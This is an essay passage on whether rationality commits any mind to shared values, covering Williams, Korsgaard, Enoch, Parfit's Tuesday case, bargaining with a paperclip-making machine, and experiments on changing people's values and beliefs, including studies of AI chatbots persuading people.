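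That tends to be true, but a mind can be competent without being right about everything. An engineer who is wrong about the age of the Earth can still build good bridges, and an employee may do better by not understanding something they are paid to deny. Functioning minds will agree mainly on matters where a mistake would get in the way of something they want.

The later comment expresses doubt that any of this extends to values, because a mind can judge other values only by its own, as Yudkowsky also argued. It compares values to directions, each of which aligns best with itself. If agreement is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, a mind's own values score 1 and any different values score less. The comparison suits a mind with one fixed goal better than it suits people, who can use some of their values to criticize others.

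Roko, another commenter, thought that a mind might need ethics to function after all. He described ethics as a way of organizing agents to perform well together, and argued that a machine that murdered people at random would lose the benefit of having them around. Prase asked how he could know what would benefit the machine. Roko had himself noted that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the best strategy only for someone who wants a shorter sentence. His argument about the machine needs a similar condition, since losing people is a setback only for a machine that has some use for them. Some philosophers hold that rationality requires more of a mind than functioning competently, and Yudkowsky's three arguments do not refute them.

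### What failure can correct

Some priors, if kept for long, make a functioning mind worse at getting what it wants. Suppose the barrel actually began with ten red balls and two white ones. After four reds and a white are drawn, six reds and one white remain, so the chance of red is 6/7. Someone offers to buy or sell, at 50 pence each, tickets that pay £1 if the next ball is red. The mind that follows Laplace's rule buys a ticket and gains about 36 pence on average. The mind that is certain the barrel began with six of each sells a ticket and loses the same amount on average, whatever it wants the money for.

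The mistake could have been the other way round. If the barrel had really held six of each, the chance of red would have been 2/7, and the buyer would have lost about 21 pence on average. So the contents of the barrel determine which prior is good, and they do not depend on what either mind believes or wants. Almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions, so minds with very different goals have a reason to get rid of a bad prior.

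They can often do so by learning. A comment on *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes someone who gives equal weight to three accounts of how the balls got into an urn. Drawing a sixth red ball rules out the account on which the urn held only five. Even a strong conviction can weaken quickly. Suppose a mind is 99 per cent confident that our barrel began with six of each and gives the other 1 per cent to the assumptions behind Laplace's rule. Six reds in a row would cut its confidence to 43 per cent, and a seventh would reduce it to zero.

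A mind that began with complete certainty could not recover in this way, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability of zero. No evidence would persuade it, and it would keep losing money. In the comments on *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky says that creatures whose priors rule out what happens do worse than they would with no expectations, and leave few offspring. Minds that can learn therefore revise their factual starting points when they fail, and minds that can't are weeded out.

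It is hard to see how this could work for terminal goals. Two minds might agree that the chance of drawing a red ball is 6/7, while one wants red balls for their own sake and the other white. If a red ball comes out, the mind that wanted white is disappointed, but it has no reason to think that it wanted the wrong thing. A terminal goal is not a prediction, so no draw could be evidence against it.

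Selection can still weed out some goals. A machine that wanted above all to be ground to dust would not last long, so we would seldom meet one. Its destruction would not show that its goal was mistaken, however, because the machine would have got what it wanted. Beliefs are different, since a false belief is false even if its holder prospers.

The contrast between factual beliefs and terminal goals is not complete. Failure can seem to correct a terminal goal, as when people who want fame for its own sake achieve it and find it unsatisfying. But they change their goal because they also care about how their lives feel, and a machine that wanted only fame would have no such reason to change. Some factual disagreements, meanwhile, never lead to different predictions. A mind that believes the barrel ceases to exist whenever nobody could possibly detect its absence will win and lose the same bets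 as everyone else.

A moral realist may say that ethics resembles pure mathematics, much of which is also far from any practical test. Mathematicians in these areas usually settle disputes by proof from shared axioms, and a mind that rejected the axioms might never suffer for it. The realist can fairly ask why ethics should meet a stricter standard. But a mind that rejected our axioms would still agree about what follows from them, and in ethics that kind of agreement would not lead it to pull the toddler off the tracks.

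## Whether being rational commits a mind to any values

Someone can accept that no argument persuades every possible mind and still think that the paperclip machine is irrational. On this view, a mind that understands the case for caring about children but stays indifferent has made a mistake, much like a mind that understands a proof but rejects the theorem. Every fully rational agent would then share at least some values. Kant held a view of this kind. It is harder to dismiss than the claim that some argument would persuade every mind, because its defenders can say that any mind that disagrees is not fully rational. They have to show that being rational takes more than true beliefs, consistent goals and skill at finding means.

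### Internal and external reasons

The classic argument against them comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which is about what we mean when we tell people they have a reason to do something. On what Williams calls the internal reading, the claim is true only if the person has a motive that the action would serve. On the external reading, it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

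On the internal reading, people can feel like doing something and still have no reason to do it. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and his wanting gin would explain why he drank it, but he has no reason to do so. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, and can have reasons they do not know about. Williams also counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation among a person's motives, along with desires, and none of these has to be selfish.

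Deliberation can change these motives. Someone with two conflicting aims may find that they can pursue one first and then the other, or may decide which matters more. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what they would enjoy. People can also lose a desire by imagining in detail what satisfying it would be like, and they can gain new desires through imagination. So a person has an internal reason to do something if they could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly, without factual mistakes, from what they already care about.

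Suppose a sick man needs medicine but insists that he doesn't care about his health. We usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But Williams says that the man has no internal reason to take the medicine if his indifference isn't based on a false belief and nothing else he cares about would lead him to want it. He adds that we seldom know that both conditions hold for anyone.

Bernard Williams takes his example of an external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family urges him to join the army for the sake of family honour. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would still say he had a reason to enlist even if they learned that none of his motives could lead him to do so, so they must mean an external reason.

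Williams then asks how Owen could come to believe this. A moving speech might win him over, but a defender of external reasons needs him to acquire the new motive by reasoning correctly. Owen has no motive to reason from, because if he could reason from an existing motive to enlisting, he would have had an internal reason all along. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. The family can say that Owen is selfish, or that things would be better if he enlisted, but Williams calls it "bluff" to add that he is being irrational.

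If Williams is right, the paperclip machine has no reason to care about children. We could still call it callous and try to stop it. His argument implies only that the machine is not overlooking a reason it has, not that its goal is as good as ours.

### The case for external reasons

Many philosophers find this conclusion intolerable when they apply it to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) traces much of the debate to a conflict between three plausible claims:

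- People have a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.
- If an act is wrong, the person has a reason not to do it.
- Some acts are wrong for anybody, whatever they want.

Suppose that ordering a genocide served some of Hitler's desires and frustrated none. If people's reasons depend on their desires, he had no reason not to order it. But if ordering it was wrong, and people always have a reason not to do what is wrong, he did have one. Philippa Foot rejected the link between wrongness and reasons, which allows one to say that Hitler acted wrongly but had no reason to refrain. Joyce concluded that moral claims are false, because they presuppose external reasons, which don't depend on a person's desires, and there are no such reasons. Those who believe in external reasons reject the claim that reasons depend on desires.

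Externalists often point out that reasons for belief do not seem to depend on desire. A husband may badly want to think that his wife is faithful, but if all the evidence suggests an affair, he has a reason to believe she is having one. This raises the question of why reasons for action should be different. An internalist may answer that belief aims at truth, so evidence bears on every belief, while action aims at getting what the agent wants. That account of action is disputed, though it fits the earlier contrast between predictions about a barrel and a preference for red balls.

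Critics also question Williams's assumption that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acted. Perhaps a reason explains why an act is worth doing, whether or not it could move the person to do it. This is a serious reply, but it separates justification from persuasion. Hitler might have had a decisive reason of this sort that no amount of clear thinking would have led him to act on. Such reasons, even if they exist, would not help anyone change the paperclip machine's mind.

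Michael Smith tried to preserve the link between justification and persuasion. He was optimistic that if all agents knew every relevant fact and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up with the same desires, whatever they had wanted at first. Joyce replied that their final desires would depend on their initial ones. This objection seems strong, since a machine that wanted only paperclips would have no conflicts to resolve, and more facts would only help it make paperclips. To defend convergence, Smith would need to show that becoming rational adds new desires as well as reconciling existing ones.

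A further difficulty with using ideal agents as a guide is that they can lack reasons that we have. In an example Smith takes from Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost a match and is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. He therefore has a good reason to stay where he is, but a fully rational version of him would be calm and have no such reason. We can repair the test by asking what the calm player would want the angry one to do, but the answer then depends heavily on what the calm player cares about.

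### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit looked for a preference that is irrational in itself, even though it involves no false belief and no mistake about means. His example, which Bostrom quotes at length, is a man who cares about the pleasures and pains of every future day except Tuesdays. When planning ahead, he always chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He does not think that Tuesday's pain will hurt less, or that he will be a different person by then. Once Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

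If this man is irrational, then rationality restricts what one may want for its own sake. Sharon Street defended him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of the case.

In one version, which is closer to Parfit's wording, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books a painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. He may have to plan on Monday how to stop himself from cancelling. This is certainly a bad way to live, but it is bad because his preferences at different times conflict.

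In the other version he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street suggests that he no longer seems obviously irrational once we imagine this vividly. He resembles a Buddhist monk who feels the heat of burning coals and remains calm. A strange evolutionary history might have given him a weekly cycle of detachment, and he would then have little reason on Monday to dread a pain that will not trouble him.

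Chappell objects that Street has changed the example. If her character sat in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He cares about a difference in how the pain feels, which merely coincides with a day of the week. Chappell prefers the example of a man who cares about Tuesdays as such. Suppose this man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with his mind altered so that he thinks it is Wednesday and cannot detach himself from the pain. If he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he chooses the intense suffering, so choosing the moderate suffering would show that he was never indifferent to them.

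Chappell's version is the better test, and most people will share his intuition that the choice is irrational. The man treats two identical pains differently because of a calendar label, so his preference is arbitrary in the sense that nothing about the pains justifies it. But the claim that he is irrational still rests on intuition. He has made no error that he could discover from his own goals, and Street can say that we find him baffling because selection would not produce a creature like him.

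Even if Chappell is right, this does little to show that a rational mind must be moral. Many people who think it doesn't matter whether a pain falls on a Tuesday still think it matters whose pain it is, so they would reject the argument that both are equally poor reasons for indifference. That argument also doesn't apply to a machine that feels no pain and cares about no one's, because the machine isn't treating some pains differently from others.

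Street gives the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts, and would want the same thing after any amount of reflection. On her theory, he is making no mistake. Real people who resemble him may be confused. Perhaps many Nazis, for example, wanted security and were badly wrong about how to get it. But few of us would think better of a torturer on learning that his goals were consistent. People who condemn Caligula mostly object to his cruelty. They need to call him irrational as well only if they think the condemnation has no force otherwise.

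### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard agrees with Street that nothing has value independently of creatures that value things. But Street thinks there is nothing in particular that every such creature has to value, while Korsgaard thinks that each of us is committed to valuing "humanity", by which she means the capacity for rational choice, wherever it occurs. Her theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that merely being an agent commits one to certain norms or values.

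The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes the argument, which one can set out in five steps.

1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. If she then acts on the desire, she treats its object as worth pursuing.
3. No independent fact made the object worth pursuing, so its value comes from her having rationally chosen it.
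4. She must therefore treat her own capacity for rational choice as valuable.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them as well, or be inconsistent.

Korsgaard's argument relies on what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves. If Camille sees herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, these roles give her reasons to paint and to be loyal to particular people. She can also ask why she should live up to any of them. Korsgaard thinks her answer has to rest on an identity she cannot set aside, that of a reflective being who needs reasons to act. A Mafioso also has a role with its own code of loyalty, but in Korsgaard's view he cannot justify his conduct by principles that would hold for everybody, so he lacks the integrity of a fully rational agent.

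A moral realist will reject step 3, but the most contested move is from step 3 to step 4. Even if Camille's choice makes painting valuable, it does not follow that Camille herself is valuable. A government can turn paper into money by declaring it money, without becoming money itself. Critics add that if whatever gives value must itself have value, one can ask what gives *it* value, and so on without end. To stop this regress, something must be a condition of value without needing a further source, and Korsgaard has to explain why the regress stops at humanity and not one step earlier.

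The paperclip machine is a test case for step 4. It could accept that paperclips matter only because it wants them, and still value its reasoning and its capacity for choice merely as means, which it should protect for as long as they help it make paperclips. It is hard to find an inconsistency in this position.

Step 5 is also open to doubt. Caligula might value his own power of choice because it is his. Ignoring other people's would be inconsistent only if he valued the power of choice in general. Korsgaard argues elsewhere that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so nobody can have reasons that count only for him. But an egoist can agree that everyone understands his reasons without agreeing that everyone shares them.

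Korsgaard answers the charge of an endless regress by saying that some principles are part of being an agent. A structure that cannot shelter anyone is not a house. Similarly, someone who never takes the means to her ends does not really act, and Korsgaard thinks that someone who acts on no principle that could hold universally is not governing herself. If we have to follow these principles to act at all, we don't need a further value to justify them.

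The comparison with a house raises a problem about bad agents. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a poor one. If the Mafioso fails the standard so completely that he is not an agent, he is not breaking a rule that applies to agents. If he is a defective agent, he can still plan a robbery, keep his word to his friends and live to old age, and he may wonder why he should want to be a better one.

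### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) turned this question into a general objection. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but lacking whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents must have. When told that it does not count as an agent and that its movements do not count as actions, it answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". Similarly, someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but that gives them a reason to follow the rules only if they have a reason to play. So even if agency comes with built-in values, Enoch thinks that we would need a separate reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency cannot supply it.

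Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity is an exercise of agency, including playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to play. Second, weighing reasons is itself something agents do, so a person cannot step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, as they can step outside chess to consider whether to play. A person who wonders whether to commit suicide may decide to stop being an agent for good, but is still acting as one while deciding.

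So anyone who seriously asks for a reason to be an agent is already an agent. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. If one of them produced the words of Enoch's shmagent, it would be reciting them like a parrot.

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that the shmagent, unable to leave agency, might take part half-heartedly without accepting its aims as its own. Ferrero returns to the comparison with chess. A person forced to play at gunpoint may make all the right moves without trying to win, and would cheat if that helped her escape, so she is only pretending to play. But a person who pretends to be an agent does so for some purpose, and is therefore acting as an agent.

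Ferrero's reply works well for agency as he describes it, the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to ask for and give them. He does not try to show that any particular values follow from this capacity, and it is doubtful that Korsgaard's do. Caligula can weigh and discuss reasons without valuing humanity. If a constitutivist says that agency includes valuing humanity, agency becomes easier to escape, because a being could plan, argue and make deals without valuing humanity. Enoch's question then applies again to this richer kind of agency. Ferrero accepts that a being very like an agent could be a problem for a particular theory of what agency involves, but he does not think it would be one for the constitutivist strategy in general.

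It is also unclear why being unable to give something up should justify it, since the paperclip machine may be unable to give up its goal. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that the norms built into agency could be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Ferrero admits that his reply leaves the sceptic with no position from which to argue but does not prove the sceptic wrong. He still thinks most people should be reasonably satisfied with it.

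Some constitutivists defend the theory in another way. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but doubts that the norms of agency get their authority from being inescapable. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems possible, since a parent can have duties to a child without having had any reason to become a parent. If Paakkunainen is right, constitutivists don't have to show that there is a reason to be an agent, but they still have to show that the reasons agency provides include a reason to care about other people.

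### What can still move a mind with different ends

Talking to a mind like the paperclip machine can still be useful, even if it does not share our goals. We can tell it relevant facts, suggest better ways to achieve its goals, point out inconsistencies among them, or offer it a bargain.

New facts can change what the paperclip machine has reason to do, as they can for the man with the petrol. If the machine plans to demolish a town to reach the iron beneath it, and a survey shows that there is no iron, it has a reason to leave the town alone. If there is iron, but scrap metal would yield more paperclips for the same effort, it has a reason to collect scrap instead. The machine keeps its goal in both cases, and it will return to the town if the facts change.

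Inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose things it values. Suppose the machine prefers steel paperclips to copper ones, copper to brass, and brass to steel, and will give up one metre of wire for each swap to a paperclip it prefers. It starts with a steel paperclip. A trader exchanges this for brass, the brass for copper, and the copper for steel. The machine has its original paperclip back but three metres less wire, and the trader can start again. Pointing this out gives the machine a reason to change at least one of its preferences, because it could have used the wire. But it can restore consistency by changing any of the three, and none of these changes would make it care about the trader. Caligula is even harder to persuade this way, because by hypothesis his goals are already consistent.

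Human beings usually give an argument more to appeal to. They have many goals, which often conflict, and imagining an outcome can show them that they do not want it. Williams saw no sharp boundary between this kind of reasoning and inspiration or conversion. He also thought that blame can sometimes give people a new reason. If a man wants others to respect him, learning that they blame him for cheating gives him a reason to stop. Blame works this way only on someone who cares about respect, which most people do but a paperclip machine need not.

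Bargaining depends on what each side could get without an agreement. Suppose two parties with different goals both want the same 100 units of a resource. If they fight, they destroy 40 units, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 60, so each can expect 30 units on average. Any division that gives each side more than 30 units is therefore better for both than fighting. An even split gives each side 20 units more than the expected result of a fight, and neither has to think the other's goal has any merit.

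Now suppose one side would win 99 times out of 100 and the fight would destroy only 2 units. The stronger side can expect 0.99 × 98 = 97.02 units from fighting, and the weaker side 0.01 × 98 = 0.98.

| | Evenly matched | One side much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Units a fight would destroy | 40 | 2 |
| Stronger (or either) side's chance of winning | 50% | 99% |
| What that side expects from fighting | 30 | 97.02 |
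| What the other side expects from fighting | 30 | 0.98 |
| Shares for the stronger (or either) side that beat fighting for both | 30 to 70 | 97.02 to 99.02 |
| Units left to bargain over | 40 | 2 |

In general, if fighting destroys d units and one side wins with probability p, both sides prefer a peaceful division when that side's share x satisfies

p(100 − d) < x < 100 − (1 − p)(100 − d).

The gap between the two limits is always d, the amount that fighting would destroy. The parties are bargaining over that amount, and their relative strength determines where the range between the limits falls. In the unequal case, the weaker side does better by settling than by fighting, but even its best settlement gives it less than 3 of the 100 units. That case lacks the rough equality that supports fairness in repeated games.

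The calculation assumes that both sides want the same units, but agreement can be easier when they want different things. If the machine wants only the iron in a region and the people want only the farmland, each may get nearly everything it wants. The calculation also assumes that the two sides agree about who would win. If both sides in the even contest think they have a 90 per cent chance, each expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units gives both of them more than 54. At least one side is badly overconfident, so an appeal to facts has to come before the bargain.

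A more serious problem is that strength can change. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, but one is growing and will soon be able to win 99 times out of 100 while destroying only 2 units. A promise to share the stock equally will then be worth little, because the stronger side could expect about 97 units by breaking it. If the other side foresees this, it may prefer fighting now, when it can expect 30 units, to waiting for an offer of less than 3.

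This would hurt the growing side too, since it can expect only 30 units from a fight today but would get 50 from an equal split that both sides trusted. It therefore has a reason to make its promise binding while the other side is still strong. Bostrom allows that it could do this by coming to value its promises for their own sake and letting the other side verify that it does. It would then have acquired a new terminal goal without anyone persuading it that promises matter. If it were already strong enough to win 99 times out of 100, it would have no such reason to bind itself.

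## Experiments on changing people's values by argument

Suppose a woman hears an argument against eating meat and stops buying chicken. We can't tell why from her purchases alone. She may only have learned how farms treat chickens. She may already have minded animal suffering and now give it more weight against convenience. Or she may care about animals for their own sake for the first time, which would be a new terminal goal.

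Changing the facts again would help to separate these explanations. If someone convinces her that the canteen's chickens do not suffer and she goes back to buying them, her refusal was instrumental, like the brother's wish to give his sister penicillin. We would also need to know what she cared about before the argument to tell whether her concern about suffering was new. Experimenters seldom check both, so we usually have to infer which explanation is right from what the argument appealed to and how they measured its effect.

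### Freedom and equality

In 1966, the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach began a long series of attempts to change people's values, working at Michigan State University. He asked students to rank eighteen values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by their importance as guiding principles. He called these "terminal values" because they describe ends rather than ways of behaving, though a student might want equality partly as a means to other things.

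Rokeach then showed the students how others at their university had ranked the list, with freedom first and equality eleventh on average. He told them that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of the civil rights movement tended to rank equality higher, and invited them to compare these results with their own answers. A student who sympathized with the movement might find he had ranked equality near the bottom. Rokeach called the method self-confrontation, and thought it worked by making people dissatisfied with themselves.

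Students who went through this procedure ranked equality and freedom higher than a control group did, and the difference lasted at least 15 to 17 months. They were also more likely to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organization, wrote to them some months after the procedure inviting them to join. So the procedure seems to have affected their behavior as well as their rankings.

Rokeach's rankings cannot show that anyone acquired a new value. Equality was on every student's list from the start, and it could rise only if something else fell. Rokeach recorded a change in how much weight students gave a value they already held. The students also needed a reason to mind the inconsistency. A student who was content to care only about his own freedom could have seen the same figures and left his ranking unchanged.

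It is also unclear which part of the procedure changed the students' values. Conformity to their peers, who had ranked equality eleventh, would have pushed it down. But the experimenter's comments made it fairly obvious which answer he admired. In a thesis at the same university, McLellan separated the procedure into feedback about a student's own rankings, feedback about peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. Students took one of four versions or a control treatment and answered the questions again four weeks later. In *Attitude Change and Values*, Brown (1972) tested how general Rokeach's method was.

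Later research suggests that people's values are fairly stable. Their priorities stay in much the same order even through life-changing events, and the changes that do occur are small and rarely the ones that theories predict. Deliberate interventions can have some effect, although the evidence is still preliminary. In 2014 Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported that leading people to persuade themselves of the importance of caring about others made them value it more, and that the increase lasted at least four weeks. Psychologists have also found that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to rise with it and opposed ones to fall. This again looks more like reweighting existing values than acquiring new ones.

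### A class on the ethics of eating meat

People may rank a value higher without acting differently, so behaviour is a better test. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. Campus dining receipts then showed what many of the students bought, so the result did not depend on self-reported diets.

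Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group (UC Riverside, 2020). Meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's purchases, while the charity group's purchases hardly changed. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reported no sign of a rebound in the two months for which the researchers had data.

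The two effects are about the same size. If the extra 14 per cent of students who came to think meat unethical had all stopped buying it, and had previously bought as much as everyone else, meat's share would have fallen by about 7 points (0.14 × 52 = 7.3). The average would have fallen by the same amount if many more students had each bought slightly less meat, and we cannot tell from the figures which happened.

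In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students in three classes. All of them read and discussed James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. The advocacy group Faunalytics reports that the students thought worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plants, and then bought less meat. The paper also cites work by Jalil and colleagues, who found a similar fall in meat purchases.

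This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can change conduct, but weak evidence that argument can produce a new terminal goal. Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farms cause a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. Hardly any student would have rejected the first step. The rest of the argument connects eating meat to cruelty that people already disapprove of, so it gives someone who is indifferent to pain no reason to change.

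Even so, something other than the argument may have changed the students' behaviour. In the first experiment Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell which part of the class was responsible. A video of caged animals may arouse pity without any argument, and students may have followed the lead of a teaching assistant or of whoever spoke most confidently. The topic was also favourable to persuasion. According to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, the researchers chose it partly because students' attitudes to meat are variable and unstable. An hour's discussion would probably do less to change a conviction held firmly since childhood.

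### Arguing from the listener's own values

Williams's account of internal reasons suggests that successful persuasion usually starts from what people already care about. If so, appealing to the listener's values should work better than appealing to the speaker's own. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer have tested a version of this idea, which they call moral reframing.

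Feinberg and Willer's best-known experiment, published in 2013, was about the environment, which American liberals tend to discuss in terms of harm and care. Some people read about the harm that humans do to nature, and others read about how pollution contaminates the air, the water and people's bodies. The second message appealed to purity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. Conservatives who read it expressed more concern for the environment than conservatives who read about harm, and the gap between them and liberals narrowed.

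Feinberg and Willer later found that conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples are "proud and patriotic Americans". *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* extended the method to the 2016 American presidential election, with the aim of weakening people's support for their own party's candidate. This was a harder test than changing an opinion about recycling, because people had already chosen a side in a bitter contest.

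Other researchers have obtained similar results on the environment. In 2016, Wolsko and colleagues found that a message combining appeals to loyalty, authority and purity reduced the political divide, but nobody can tell which of the three values persuaded people. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, a preregistered replication, therefore used a separate message for each value, after checking with 96 American adults that each message conveyed what it was meant to. Preregistration matters because a researcher who can choose among several values, measures of concern and definitions of "conservative" will sometimes find an effect by chance.

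A conservative persuaded by the purity message does not seem to have gained a new terminal goal. He already wanted purity, and now believes that clean rivers are an example of it. People who share a value can still disagree widely about what it covers, as when two believers in equality disagree about whether it extends to foreigners. Much moral argument is about what a value covers, and it can greatly change what people support without changing the values they would list.

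Moral reframing could also work by making the writer seem like one of the reader's own group. A writer who speaks of patriotism sounds like a conservative, so conservatives may trust her. Her argument might then persuade them even if they haven't followed it.

### Changing beliefs about facts

Changing people's minds about facts should be easier than changing their values, because people can point to evidence. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this, because psychologists have often thought that people believe them to satisfy psychological needs, which evidence would not address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too general. They had each believer discuss a theory with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that person's specific reasons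 over three rounds. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracies that nobody had mentioned also fell slightly.

The paper has since needed correcting. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a programming error had added extraneous rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal, *Science*, that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released the corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses and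 the same reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The finding therefore looks sound despite the errors in the original data.

The same group later tested the chatbot on much newer conspiracy theories, about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they compared its debunking conversations to a fact sheet and to an unrelated chat, among 1,514 American believers. The chatbot could counter these theories too, even though little was yet known about either event and its replies sometimes had to include that caveat.

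A fall of 20 per cent is substantial but leaves much of the belief intact. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of a plot would still be 64 per cent sure. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, made this point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. He added that the longings that drew people to the theories remained, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves the eater hungry.

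If Sutton is right, these conversations changed beliefs but not terminal goals. They could still matter morally. In an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, a similar conversation weakened the belief, and participants who had started out unfavourable to Jews came to view them more favourably. A man who hates a group because he thinks it is plotting against his family may be protecting something that most people value. Removing the false belief can remove much of the hatred without changing his mind about whether families matter.

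### Machines against champion debaters

A language model is also useful for testing how far argument can go, because it doesn't tire and has an enormous stock of facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared several leading models with people of varying skill in persuasion. Across four experiments, the models and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

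The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the proposals. Some later returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift in agreement (points) |
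|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations (median) | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | Instructions to rely on information | 13.9 |

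The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Among participants who first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they produced more text. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how much people changed their views.

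Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, on their partner's values or on sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Research on moral reframing suggests they should have done better. But a clumsy appeal to someone's values is probably worse than none, and these persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison is not a fair test of either approach.

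False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or invented things. So even if an argument eventually persuaded everyone who heard it, that would not show that its conclusion was justified, because the audience might have run out of ways to check.

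These experiments measured agreement with particular policies rather than what people want for its own sake. Someone who has always wanted to save lives may come to support a proposal because she hears that it would do so. The link with factual claims suggests that much of the effect worked this way, but the researchers cannot rule out other explanations. For example, a long list of claims may simply make a case look strong.

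In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Such facts matter to people who already care whether children are fed, because these people learn that a pound will do more good than they had thought.

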